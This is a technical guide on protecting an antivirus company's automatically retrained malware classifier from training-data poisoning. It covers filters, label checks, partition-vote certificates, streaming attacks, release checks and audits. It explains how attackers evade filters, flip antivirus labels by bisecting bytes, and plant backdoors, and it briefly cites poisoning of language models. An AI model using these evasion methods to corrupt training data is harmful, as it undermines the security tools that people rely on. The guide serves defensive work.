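Genuine duplicates can also be useful because they can outnumber poisoned copies. A reasonable compromise is to drop repeats from the same account, keep those from different accounts, and send any row that appears with both labels to an analyst. An attacker can evade all of these checks by making each copy slightly different.

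Outlier filters flag rows that differ from the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) is the classic case against relying on them alone. The paper tested five filters, each of which dropped the most unusual 5% of rows in each class.

| What the filter measures | How the attack gets past it |
|---|---|
| Distance from the average of the row's class | Keeps every poisoned row within the limit |
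| The same distance, but only along the line between the two class averages | Keeps every poisoned row within the limit |
| Loss under a model trained on all the data | Chooses rows that the poisoned model will fit well |
| How far the row departs from the main patterns of variation in the data | Places many poisoned rows together |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest row | Places many poisoned rows together |

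Two of the three attacks Koh and colleagues developed start with a bad model that the attacker wants the defender to learn. The attacker trains this model on the clean data plus some test rows with their labels flipped, so that it fits the clean data fairly well but makes many errors on the test set. The attacker then searches for rows that stay within the filters' limits and move the defender's training towards this model. For the linear classifiers in the study, Koh and colleagues proved that copies of two distinct rows, one per class, can do as much damage as many different rows. The copies are one another's nearest neighbours, so the last filter in the table keeps them.

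Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error on the Enron spam dataset from 3% to 24%, and on a set of film reviews from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the defender used. The fastest attack reached 17% error on Enron in 27 seconds. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same defences.

Although these attackers knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, and could choose labels, they barely affected a classifier that separates handwritten ones from sevens. The loss filter also prevented much of the damage when the defender used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one the attacker expected. This should help a company whose search might pick any of several models. None of the five filters removes duplicates. Removing them would have weakened an attack built from copies, at least until the attacker varied the copies.

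Filtering removes useful training data even when nobody attacks. Dropping 5% of the company's 16,000 training files removes 800. Even if the filter caught all 240 poisoned files, it would also discard 560 unpoisoned ones, probably including some of the newest malware. The company should still keep the simple distance filter, because without a limit on distance, a few extreme rows can move a linear model almost anywhere.

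### Attacks designed to avoid detection

*TraceGuard* (2026) notes that, in general, once a defence treats some feature of the data as a sign of poison, an attacker can suppress that feature and keep the harmful effect.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested a filter that looks for training examples with unusual influence on a model that summarises text. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the filter found 90.4% of the poisoned examples. That fell to 73.8% when the attacker spread them evenly across the range of influence. A separate test of the finished models still flagged every poisoned model, though narrowly, with an average score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5.

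*SAGE*, which filters new data by comparing it with verified clean and poisoned examples, makes no claim about an attacker who knows those examples. A new kind of poison that resembles none of them is a more basic problem, because an attacker can use it without knowing the examples. *SAGE* leaves tests of both cases to later work. Knowing how an attack works may not help the defender. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoning of language models that survived 11 data-level defences, even when the defender knew exactly how the poison was inserted.

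An attacker may not need to know anything about a filter to get past it. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict a number instead of a class. They designed an attack against a model with no defence, balancing the damage it does against the risk of detection. The attack still got past existing filters, and in some cases filtering left the model less accurate than using no filter. Most of these filters need an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and a wrong estimate can harm even a clean model. Their filter, BayesClean, avoids the estimate by judging each row against the model's uncertainty. It did better than earlier filters when the attack was stealthy and many rows were poisoned.

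Less conspicuous rows do less damage, so an attacker trying to avoid detection needs more of them. This is a good reason to combine filters with source caps, because the filter forces the attacker to use weaker rows and the cap limits how many the attacker can send.

### Checking the labels

The company's threat model assumes that the criminal group can't set the labels on its files. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason to drop that assumption. Antivirus engines often detect malware by short sequences of bytes, while a machine learning classifier usually relies on broader properties of the file. An attacker can therefore change a few bytes to reverse the engines' classification while leaving the features the classifier uses almost the same.

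To find the right bytes, the attacker overwrites the second half of a malicious file and submits it to an engine. If the engine labels the file harmless, an important byte lies in the overwritten half. Otherwise, the attacker searches the first half in the same way. The attacker keeps halving the range until one byte is left, then repeats the search for others. Overwriting these bytes makes the engine label the malicious file harmless. Copying such bytes into a harmless program can make the engine label that program malicious. The attacker then makes several slightly different versions of each file and submits them all.

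Yang and colleagues used 13 antivirus engines to label the data for eight malware detectors. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. The poisoned detectors misclassified 92.08% of the original targets on average, although the poison for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data. The detectors' ordinary performance hardly changed. The attack still succeeded 82.14% of the time against the best of six defences.

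Yang and colleagues also submitted altered files to VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus engines. Adding bytes to harmless programs pushed them past the number of detections commonly used to call a file malicious. Altered malware got far fewer detections, but they describe attacks in this direction only as a potential risk. For the company, 0.06% of the training data would be about 10 files. If the same rate applied, 240 files could cover 24 targets.

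Analysts could catch such files by running them or studying their code, but at 15 minutes each, 16,000 files would take 4,000 hours. A random sample of 400 would take 100 hours and contain about six of the group's 240 files. The company will find more by training a model only on trusted files and reviewing the submissions whose labels differ from its predictions. It can also hold new files back for a few weeks and scan them again with updated engines, though this delays training the classifier on new threats.

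Label checks waste little good data if analysts correct the errors they find. Automatically dropping every file on which antivirus engines disagree would waste more, because the engines often disagree about new malware. Label checks can't stop a backdoor made from harmless programs that contain the trigger, because those programs are labeled correctly.

### Fifty models and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a different approach, which tolerates poisoned data without finding it. The company would use a hash function to turn each training file into a large number, divide that number by 50, and use the remainder to assign the file to one of 50 groups. With 16,000 files, each group would get about 320. The company would then train one model on each group, and the 50 models would vote on every new file.

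Each file's group has to depend only on the file itself. If the company assigned files to groups in turn, removing one would shift all the later ones into different groups. If a hash of the file determines its group, adding or removing a file changes only one group, and therefore one model and at most one vote.

Suppose 38 models call a program malicious and 12 call it harmless, a lead of 26 votes. When one model switches sides, the malicious count falls by one and the harmless count rises by one, so the lead shrinks by 2. After $r$ added or removed training files, the lead $G$ satisfies

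$$
G \ge 38 - 12 - 2r = 26 - 2r
$$

After 12 changes, the lead is still at least 2. After 13, the vote could be tied at 25 each. The verdict therefore survives 13 changes if the company counts a tie as malicious, and 12 if it counts a tie as harmless. In general, the number of changes that a verdict is certain to survive is

$$
\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}} - t}{2} \right\rfloor
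$$

where $n_{\text{win}}$ and $n_{\text{lose}}$ are the two vote counts, $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the current winner and 1 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The counting is the same as in the margin rule for validation rows.

Replacing a file counts as two changes because it removes one file and adds another, possibly in a different group. The 38–12 verdict stays the same after six replacements under either tie rule. Changing a label counts as one change if the hash ignores labels, because the file stays in its group.

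This certificate covers a single verdict. The company has only the data it received, but the argument works from that data back to the clean data as well as the other way around. If an attacker added no more than 12 files, models trained without those files would have reached the same verdict. That verdict could still be wrong, because clean data can also produce bad models.

The certificate also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate applies to inputs containing a trigger, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. The company doesn't need to know the trigger, since it only has to count the votes on the file it is classifying.

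### Making the certificate large enough

The criminals can get about 240 files into training, but even a unanimous vote of 50 models is certified to withstand no more than 25 changes. They could put about five files with the trigger into each of the 50 groups of training files. If five were enough for a model to learn the trigger, all 50 models would classify the malware as harmless, and their unanimous vote would be falsely reassuring. To cover 240 added files, the company would need at least 480 groups of about 33 files each, and every model would have to agree.

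Levine and Feizi's image experiments show the downside of smaller groups. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with half the test images still having a certified correct answer.

| Dataset | Groups | Images per group | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
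| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting recovers much of the accuracy the single models lose, especially on easy problems such as MNIST. On the other two datasets, using more groups reduced both the certificate and the accuracy, because the models became too weak to agree. Malware features may be easier than photographs to learn from 320 examples, but the company would have to test this.

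Levine and Feizi also describe a more accurate version of their defense against attackers who can change labels but can't add or alter files. Each model learns general features from all the images but uses only its own group's labels. With 50 groups on CIFAR-10, accuracy rises to 90.9%, and half the test images are still classified correctly after 25 labels are changed. The company can't rely on this version because its attackers supply the files.

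The company would do better to hash the account name instead of the file. All of an account's files would then go into the same group, so three hostile accounts could change at most three votes, however many files they sent. Any verdict of 29 to 21 or wider would stay the same. Levine and Feizi didn't test this, but their proof still works if the company counts accounts instead of files. The groups would be less even in size and might each lack some types of malware, which would lower accuracy. The company would also rely on its account records, because an attacker with 50 accounts could reach most of the groups.

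### How an AutoML search can void the proof

The proof holds only if an untouched group always produces the same model. An ordinary AutoML run can easily break this condition. Suppose the company searches for the best hyperparameters on all 16,000 files and then uses them to train the 50 models. One added file could change the selected tree depth from six to ten. All 50 models would then change, and the certificate would not hold even for a unanimous vote.

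The search therefore has to run separately inside each group, using a validation set taken from that group's own files. The same applies to anything else the software learns from the data, including how to rescale columns, fill in missing values and select features. The code Levine and Feizi built on violated this rule slightly by normalising the images with constants from the whole training set, and they corrected it.

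Earlier screening can also void the proof. If a filter drops the most unusual 5% of all the files, one added file can change which honest files it drops, and so change several groups. The company should run the filter inside each group or use a fixed limit derived from trusted files. It should also choose the number of groups in advance.

Each search also has to be repeatable. Levine and Feizi sort the training rows and fix a different random seed for each group. An AutoML user also has to limit the search by number of candidates instead of by time, because a timed search might finish fewer candidates on a busy computer and select a different model.

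The company can keep the proof with less computation by choosing the hyperparameters once, using only trusted files to train and score the candidates, and applying that choice to all 50 groups. Outsiders can't influence the choice, so the proof can treat it as a constant. Scoring on trusted files isn't enough if the candidates train on submitted ones, because the submissions could still affect which candidate wins.

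### The cost of 50 searches

Fifty searches can take less than 50 times as long as one. Suppose each group of 320 files has 256 for training and 64 for validation, and each search tries 64 candidates. The table assumes that training time depends only on the number of files.

| Procedure | Training runs | Files read in training |
|---|---|---|
| One search on 16,000 files | 64 | 1,024,000 |
| 50 searches with one split each | 3,200 | 819,200 |
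| 50 searches with five-fold cross-validation | 16,000 | 4,096,000 |

The 50 searches with one split read fewer files than the single search because they set aside a fifth of the training data for validation. But every run also has a fixed start-up time. At two seconds per run, that adds about two minutes to the single search and nearly two hours to the 50 searches, unless the company runs them in parallel. Levine and Feizi saw the same effect on MNIST, where 1,200 models took about 6.6 hours in total on one graphics processor and 3,000 smaller training jobs took 13.5 hours.

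Choosing a good candidate is harder than finding the computing time. With 64 validation files, each file changes measured accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and a candidate with a true accuracy of 90% will typically score almost 4 points too high or too low by chance, so the search will often pick a mediocre candidate. Cross-validation inside the group gives a steadier estimate but requires five times as much training, and a simple configuration chosen on trusted files may do just as well.

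The product also has to run 50 models on every file it scans. A limit of 20 milliseconds on one processor leaves only 0.4 milliseconds for each model, which rules out a large ensemble in each group.

### Later partition defences

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents Finite Aggregation as an extension of Levine and Feizi's method. Finite Aggregation divides the data into smaller groups and uses each group to train several models. Each row affects more than one model, but the defender knows which ones. The certificate can therefore account for poisoned rows that affect the same models, and so corrupt fewer models in total than if they each affected different ones. The defender has to train and run more models.

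*Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) describes another improvement, in which Rezaei and colleagues add a second vote between the two leading classes. This can help when there are many classes, but when the only classes are "malicious" and "harmless", the second vote would repeat the first.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean rows to classify an input correctly, a training set of $N$ rows can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the company's classifier needs 320 files, that is on the order of 50 poisoned files out of 16,000. If the conjecture is true, partition methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the most efficient learner. Reducing the number of files a classifier needs would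 then help more than improving the voting method.

### Ensembles under attack

A certificate gives the worst case, so an ensemble might still do well against ordinary attacks larger than the certificate covers. Bena and colleagues tested this with ensembles of 3 to 33 models on two tabular datasets, one of spam emails and one of molecules. The attacker flipped the labels of 2% to 11% of the training rows to make the model miss more of one class, such as spam. They measured recall, the share of that class that the model finds.

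They compared hashing with a method that first estimates how suspicious each row is, from its distance to the boundary between the classes, its neighbours and the class averages. One version, called Sink, sends all the most suspicious rows to a single model. If the estimates are right, most of the poison can affect only one vote, and the company doesn't have to discard any data.

On the spam data, the hash ensembles raised recall by an average of 0.014 over a single model, and the best suspicion-based version raised it by 0.020. That version's gain was 0.047 when the attacker had poisoned at least 6% of the rows. When the attacker had poisoned 5% or less, the suspicion-based ensembles did slightly worse than a single model on average. A poor rule for combining the suspicion scores cut recall by 0.468.

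Ensembles did worse on the molecule data, which had only 1,525 training rows. Even when the researchers gave the method the exact list of poisoned rows, the ensembles averaged 0.722 recall, compared with 0.793 for a single model. The poisoned rows were concentrated in a few regions of the data, so moving them left some models with almost no examples from those regions.

The favourable results are also somewhat optimistic, because the attacker didn't know about the defence and the researchers set a different suspicion threshold for each of their two attacks. A company couldn't do that without knowing which attack to expect. Sorting rows by suspicion also invalidates the certificate, because adding one row can change other rows' suspicion scores and move them to different groups. For a company that expects 1.5% poison, the study gives little reason to expect an ensemble to improve recall, so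 the certificate is the better reason to use one.

### Why default AutoML ensembles have no such guarantee

Many AutoML tools already combine several models, but they usually train those models on the same files. With five-fold cross-validation, each file helps train four of the five models. If a tool then stacks the models, each file can also influence the model that combines their predictions.

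Bagging, the method behind random forests, gives each model a random sample of the training rows. If the software draws 16,000 files with replacement from a set of 16,000, the chance that a given file appears in the sample is

$$
1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{16{,}000}\right)^{16{,}000} \approx 0.632
$$

One file therefore reaches about 32 of 50 models. If it could change the votes of all the models it reaches, it could overturn the 38–12 result on its own. In practice, a single file rarely has that much influence, and bagging may well reduce the harm from poisoning, but the vote count doesn't prove that it does.

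Bagging can certify robustness to poisoning if each model trains on a very small sample. Bena and colleagues describe such a certificate by Jia and colleagues, which Levine and Feizi note is only probabilistic because the samples are random. AutoML tools aim for accuracy, which favours large samples. Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation to give each model half the data, but one poisoned row would then affect half the ensemble.

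Choosing the ensemble's members and their weights on shared validation data creates another link between the members, even if they trained on separate files. A company that wants the certificate therefore has to split the files into groups and count the votes itself, using the AutoML software only within each group and giving every model's vote equal weight.

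## Retraining automatically on new data

New malware appears every day, so the antivirus company has to keep retraining its classifier. Suppose it adds 500 submitted files every Monday, drops the 500 oldest and retrains. The company designed its source caps for a single dataset. If a cap of 100 files per account resets each week, three accounts can send 3,900 files in a 13-week quarter instead of 300. The cap therefore has to cover a longer period, such as three months.

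### What a stream gives the attacker

A group that poisons a fixed dataset gets one attempt. Against weekly retraining it gets 13 a quarter, and it can buy the antivirus product and scan its own files after each update to see what changed. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a control problem, like steering a vehicle. At step $t$ the attacker sees the current model $\theta_t$ and the next honest row $z_t$, and replaces that row with $a_t$ at a cost of

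$$
g = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)
$$

The first term measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, the second measures how much the attacker altered the row, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, looks at the result and plans again. It doesn't know which rows will arrive later, but it can estimate them from those it has seen. This attacker can read the model and alter any row, so it is much stronger than the criminal group.

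An attacker can also poison a stream of training data gradually. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector that uses one week's network traffic to learn what is normal for the next. The attacker adds junk traffic in advance so that a later flood looks normal. With clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. After one week of junk that raised traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 24%. In a slower version, called Boiling Frog, traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, and the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

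Some pipelines retrain only on data that raised no alarm. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) notes that this rule admits only gradual changes, so the poisoned data has to stay undetected. An attacker who doesn't know the retraining schedule also has to send the poisoned data several times.

An attacker can also poison data gradually to set up a sudden drop in accuracy. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier for 20,000 updates, then altered the images in the next 1,000. Accuracy stayed close to normal, but the model became extremely sensitive to one batch. That batch cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% in a single update, although its images were clean. Without the earlier poisoning, one poisoned batch lowered accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

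The attack altered every image during the preparation, but these were only 4.76% of the images the model had trained on. Poisoning rates on a stream are therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states the total used to calculate them. For the company, 23 hostile files would be 4.6% of one week's new files but about 0.1% of all 20,000. The attack also needs a model that continues training from its last state, so retraining from scratch on stored files should stop it.

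### Telling poison from ordinary change

Malware changes even when nobody attacks the training data, a process researchers call concept drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining only when a detector finds drift. Retraining only after detected drift gave similar accuracy with fewer retrainings. The detectors use only the files' features, because correct labels for new malware are rarely available. They can detect that the data changed but not why, and gradual drift is harder to detect than sudden drift.

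*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes poisoned examples that imitate a new kind of data. An attacker can also send such examples while the real data is changing, so that they contradict what the model needs to learn.

To poison a pipeline that retrains on its most unusual files, an attacker needs poisoned files that look unusual enough for the pipeline to collect and later malware that looks ordinary enough to escape inspection. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied this attack in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, using correctly labelled harmless programs that carry a trigger as the poison. Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. Some of the drift detectors compressed files with an autoencoder. To tell many poisoned files apart, the autoencoder moved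 files with the trigger away from the centre of the harmless class, which made them look suspicious.

The poison also added less than the headline success rates suggest, because much of the backdoor's effect came from a weakness the classifier already had. With the smallest change allowed to Windows files, the trigger fooled an unpoisoned classifier 77.7% of the time and a poisoned one 85.5%. With the largest change, it fooled both every time.

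### Poisoned malware in a continuous feed

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, May 2026) is the closest match to the company's situation. It used 12,500 Windows programs and a boosted-tree classifier. The attacker altered real malware in two ways that kept it working, by adding entries to the import table (the list of outside functions that a program uses) and by adding sections copied from harmless programs.

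The attacker couldn't see the defender's model or private training data, so they trained a random forest on public data, assuming that the defender used similar features. They then searched for additions to the malware that made the forest classify it as harmless. The researchers then added the altered malware to the defender's training data with the label "harmless".

| Additions to each file | Poisoned share | Malware detected | False alarms | AUC |
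|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.992 |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.992 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.993 |
| 8 imports and 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.992 |

The smallest alteration caused the most damage and used the least poisoned data. The classifier still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before, so its AUC hardly changed. But its threshold, the score above which a file counts as malware, rose from 0.597 to 0.794. The model would have passed a release check based on AUC, and a check on false alarms would have shown an improvement.

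Dolejš and colleagues suggest that slightly altered files do more harm because they lie closer to the classifier's boundary, but the detection threshold may be a simpler explanation. The defender set it to keep false alarms low, and malware labeled "harmless" counts as a false alarm whenever it gets a high score. Raising the threshold removes these apparent false alarms, and barely altered malware would raise it the most. If so, the defender could recover most of the lost detections by using trusted files to set the threshold.

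The same altered files did no noticeable harm when they were labeled correctly, so the criminal group would also have to fool the antivirus engines, for example by changing the bytes the engines look for.

The defence that helped was a filter of three more boosted-tree models, trained on separate files. One examined the distribution of bytes, another the text strings and libraries, and the third the file's structure. A file entered the training data only if it passed all three. The filter stopped 95.6% of the files with eight imports and eight sections, and the structural model alone stopped 94.2%. The study reports that added imports are easy to detect, but does not report the share stopped for the two-import files, which did the most damage.

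The filter also kept only 84.5% of clean data, so the company would lose or have to review about 78 of its 500 new files each week. The study poisoned the data only once, so it did not test the filter against an attacker who adjusts the files every week.

### An online AutoML test with every row poisoned

*Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, October 2026) tested five models that update with each new row of network traffic from Internet of Things devices such as cameras and sensors. Two were decision trees (Hoeffding Tree and Hoeffding Adaptive Tree) and three were ensembles (Leveraging Bagging, Adaptive Random Forest and Streaming Random Patches). One attack replaced labels with wrong ones. The other kept the labels but added random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range.

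The defence was adversarial training, done here by adding a copy of the training rows altered by the same attack method. At the highest poisoning rate, 1.0, the best defended models reached F1 scores of 0.904 against wrong labels and 0.933 against noise. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall.

A rate of 1.0 means that the attack altered every training row. The attack didn't adapt to the defence, which imitated the attack. The scores are consistent with a two-class problem, where flipping a wrong label makes it right again. If the attack flipped every label, the defender's copies would supply the correct ones.

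The table gives F1 scores for the two winning learners, with and without the defence.

| Learner and attack | Defence | No poison | Rate 0.4 | Rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Random Patches, wrong labels | No | 0.911 | 0.391 | 0.049 |
| Streaming Random Patches, wrong labels | Yes | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.904 |
| Leveraging Bagging, noise | No | 0.909 | 0.709 | 0.937 |
| Leveraging Bagging, noise | Yes | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.933 |

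Against wrong labels, the defence ruined the model when there was no attack and worked only when every label was wrong. This pattern would make sense if the defence was flipping labels back, though two other defended learners still scored 0.006 at the strongest setting. Against noise, the defence helped Leveraging Bagging at a rate of 0.4, but at 1.0 the undefended model did slightly better.

Even the high scores are less impressive than they look. Several models have an accuracy of 0.942 and a precision of 0.888. A model that always chose the more common class would get the same scores if that class made up 94.2% of the rows. Its F1 would be 0.914, higher than the 0.904 that the best of the defended models scored against wrong labels.

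Drift alarms also failed to detect the poisoning, since none coincided with a row whose label the attack had flipped. The undefended Hoeffding Tree raised 13 alarms on clean data. Nwokoye and colleagues used one dataset and didn't compare repeated runs. They also report the learners separately, so the study doesn't show which one an automatic search would select under attack. The study gives the company no reason to rely on adversarial training instead of release checks.

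### Checks before each release

Attackers try to corrupt models through retraining. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He recommends limiting each user's contribution, comparing every new classifier with the previous one, and testing it on a fixed set before launch.

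The company should first quarantine new files for four weeks, which gives the antivirus engines time to catch up and slows the attackers' trial and error. Files sent in the first week affect the product only in the fifth, so the attackers can learn from about three rounds a quarter instead of 13. In the meantime, the company will need ordinary signatures to cover new threats.

An automatic retraining pipeline must also protect its stored files. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) poisoned the small store of old examples that a network intrusion detector reuses at every update. A backdoor in the store let through 95–100% of attacks that contained the trigger, while overall accuracy stayed above 97%.

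Next, the company should score the new and current models on the same trusted set. Because each pass or fail reveals something about this set, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how many labelled examples a test needs if the developer sees the result each time:

$$
n = \frac{H \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}
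$$

Here $H$ is the number of models tested, $\delta$ the accepted chance of a wrong estimate and $\varepsilon$ the margin of error. Measuring accuracy within 5 points with a $\delta$ of 0.0001 takes 1,843 examples for a single test and 6,279 for 32 tests. With a margin of 1 point, 32 tests need 156,955 examples. Comparing similar models can take far fewer labels, but the company should still replace the trusted set regularly, because an outsider who notices whether an update shipped also learns whether it passed.

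Finally, the company should limit how many predictions one update may change. This check needs no labels, so the company can run it on tens of thousands of recent files. If the pipeline also repeats its model search, a switch from boosted trees to a random forest may exceed the limit even without an attack. Analysts should review such a switch as a separate release.

### One update, then thirteen

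Suppose the trusted set has 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files. The current model misses 60 of the malicious files and raises 40 false alarms, so its accuracy is 95%. After an ordinary update, the new model misses seven malicious files that the old one caught and catches five that the old one missed. On the harmless files, it makes five new errors and corrects four. The update has changed 21 predictions and lowered accuracy to 94.85%.

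Suppose the criminal group poisons the data slowly, so that each updated model misses three more malicious files than the one before. The table leaves out chance variation in those extra misses and assumes that about 21 other predictions differ in any comparison.

| Check on trusted files | Weekly limit | Ordinary update | One week of the attack | Three-month limit | After 13 weeks of the attack |
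|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra malware missed | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 39 |
| Extra false alarms | 10 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Predictions changed | 40 | 21 | 24 | 80 | 60 |

Every weekly update passes, but the new model fails the comparison with the model from three months earlier because it misses 39 more malicious files. Detection has fallen from 94.0% to 90.1%. If the company makes this longer comparison every week, the update fails in the sixth week, when the new model misses 18 more malicious files than the older one.

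Tightening the weekly limit to two files wouldn't be practical, because an ordinary update changes 12 verdicts on malware and a net loss of three or four can easily happen by chance. If the company retrains from scratch, these chance differences shouldn't build up from week to week as the attack's losses do.

The extra misses may also be concentrated in one malware family. If the trusted set has 40 files from one ransomware family and all 39 extra misses are among them, the product has almost stopped detecting that family, although overall accuracy is still 93.05%. The company should therefore also count misses by family. It should also keep a model from a year earlier for comparison, because an attack that adds one miss a week passes the three-month check but adds 52 misses in a year.

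The long comparison has to use the same files for both models. If the company replaced all the old malware in the trusted set with new malware, the old model would do badly because it wasn't trained on that malware, and a poisoned new model could still look better. The company can use a separate set of recent trusted files to check whether the new model is learning about current threats.

A backdoor could still pass every check in the table, but running the old model alongside the new one on incoming files may reveal it. If the old model was trained before the poisoning, it may flag malware that the new model misses because of the trigger. Analysts should look first at files that only the old model flags.

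### Rolling back

When the long comparison fails, the company should stop releasing updates and score all its stored models on the trusted set to see when the losses began. It can then restore the last good model. But the poisoned files are still in the training data, so the next retrained model would learn from them again.

For each release, the company needs to keep the exact training and validation files, their labels and source records, the search settings and seeds, and the finished model. It can then return to the data behind the last good model, add later files from one group of accounts at a time, and retrain to see which group brings the losses back. This test may miss poison spread across many accounts, since each group might cause only a small loss.

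Restoring a model from six weeks earlier also removes what the classifier has learned since then about new malware. The company can recover some of that protection by retraining on the old data plus only those new files that analysts have checked, then putting the retrained model through the same release checks.

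## Auditing a finished AutoML run

The records that the antivirus company keeps for rollbacks also let it check a finished run before release. The usual release checks compare a new model with an older one, so they don't work for a first model or for one whose predecessor was already poisoned. An audit examines the whole run. Someone who didn't run the search should do it, with access to the archive and the trusted set.

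The auditor and the company should agree on the stopping rules before either sees a result.

| Step | Evidence needed | Finding that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the records | Hashes of the data, code, search space, seeds and logs, made during the run | A mismatch or missing run that nobody can explain |
| 2. Rerun the search | The archived files and the same software versions | The recorded seed gives a different winner and nobody can explain why |
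| 3. Re-score the leading candidates | Frozen models, and trusted files that the search never used | Another candidate beats the winner by more than three standard errors |
| 4. Train a fixed baseline | One simple configuration chosen before the search | The baseline does as well as the winner, or the winner depends on one suspicious column |
| 5. Leave out each source | A source record for every file | Leaving out one source improves accuracy by more than chance explains |
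| 6. Inject known poison | A planned budget and a tolerable loss of accuracy | The loss at that budget exceeds the limit |
| 7. Inspect the model | The exported model and its training code | A part nobody can explain, or a harmless change that hides most malware |

### Checking the records

A single hash of the whole dataset shows that something changed but not which row. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) uses a Merkle tree instead. It hashes each row's identifier, label and files together, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Changing one label changes the root, and checking one of the company's 20,000 files against it takes about 15 hashes. If the company publishes the root in a log that nobody can rewrite, an employee can't alter the data later and replace the root to match. The hashes can't detect a label that was already wrong when they were computed.

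The auditor should also recalculate every score from saved predictions. This check would catch an error in the AutoML study by Saad and colleagues, which lists the tool PyCaret's balanced accuracy on a set of fake reviews as 97.47% and its ordinary accuracy as 87.50%. A balanced accuracy of 97.47% means that each of the two classes has a recall of at least 94.94%. Ordinary accuracy always lies between the two recalls, so these figures can't come from the same predictions. If the balanced accuracy should be 87.47%, PyCaret's average over its eight datasets falls from 94.2% to 93.0%, below MLJAR's 93.5% on the same datasets.

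AutoML tools don't record everything an auditor needs. H2O keeps a ranked list of models and a log of events. FLAML can write its trials to a file, but by default it logs only those that improved on the best score so far. Saad and colleagues sometimes couldn't identify the models inside an ensemble. A tool's log also can't show rows that someone removed before starting the software, or an earlier run that someone deleted. The company should therefore keep a log outside the tool, with an entry for every launch and each candidate's prediction for every validation file.

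### Running the search again

The auditor first repeats the run with the recorded seed. A small difference in scores may have a harmless cause. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZKBoost* that rounding can make training with XGBoost, the boosted-tree library, give different results on different hardware or with a different compiler. When two candidates are almost tied, rounding could change the winner. A time limit or parallel training of neural networks can also change it.

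Next, the auditor runs the search with 19 new seeds. If nobody picked the original seed for its result, the original run has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. If an employee tried 50 seeds and kept the best, that chance is 50 in 69, or about 72%. A top score is therefore a reason to look for missing runs, but it doesn't prove that someone hid them.

Reruns can't clear the data. The same poisoned files may well lead every search to the same bad choice.

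### Re-scoring the leaders

The auditor records a hash of each finalist before choosing the trusted files, so that nobody can adjust a model to suit them. All the finalists then classify the same files.

Suppose candidate A won the search and candidate B came second. The figures below are invented, as are those in the later examples.

| Files scored | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
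| 2,000 submitted validation files | 56 | 44 | 12 |
| 2,000 trusted files, first case | 46 | 54 | −8 |
| 2,000 trusted files, second case | 28 | 72 | −44 |

If A and B are equally good, each file on which they disagree is like a coin toss. The standard error of the lead, its typical variation by chance, is the square root of the number of disagreements:

$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{n_A + n_B} = \sqrt{100} = 10
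$$

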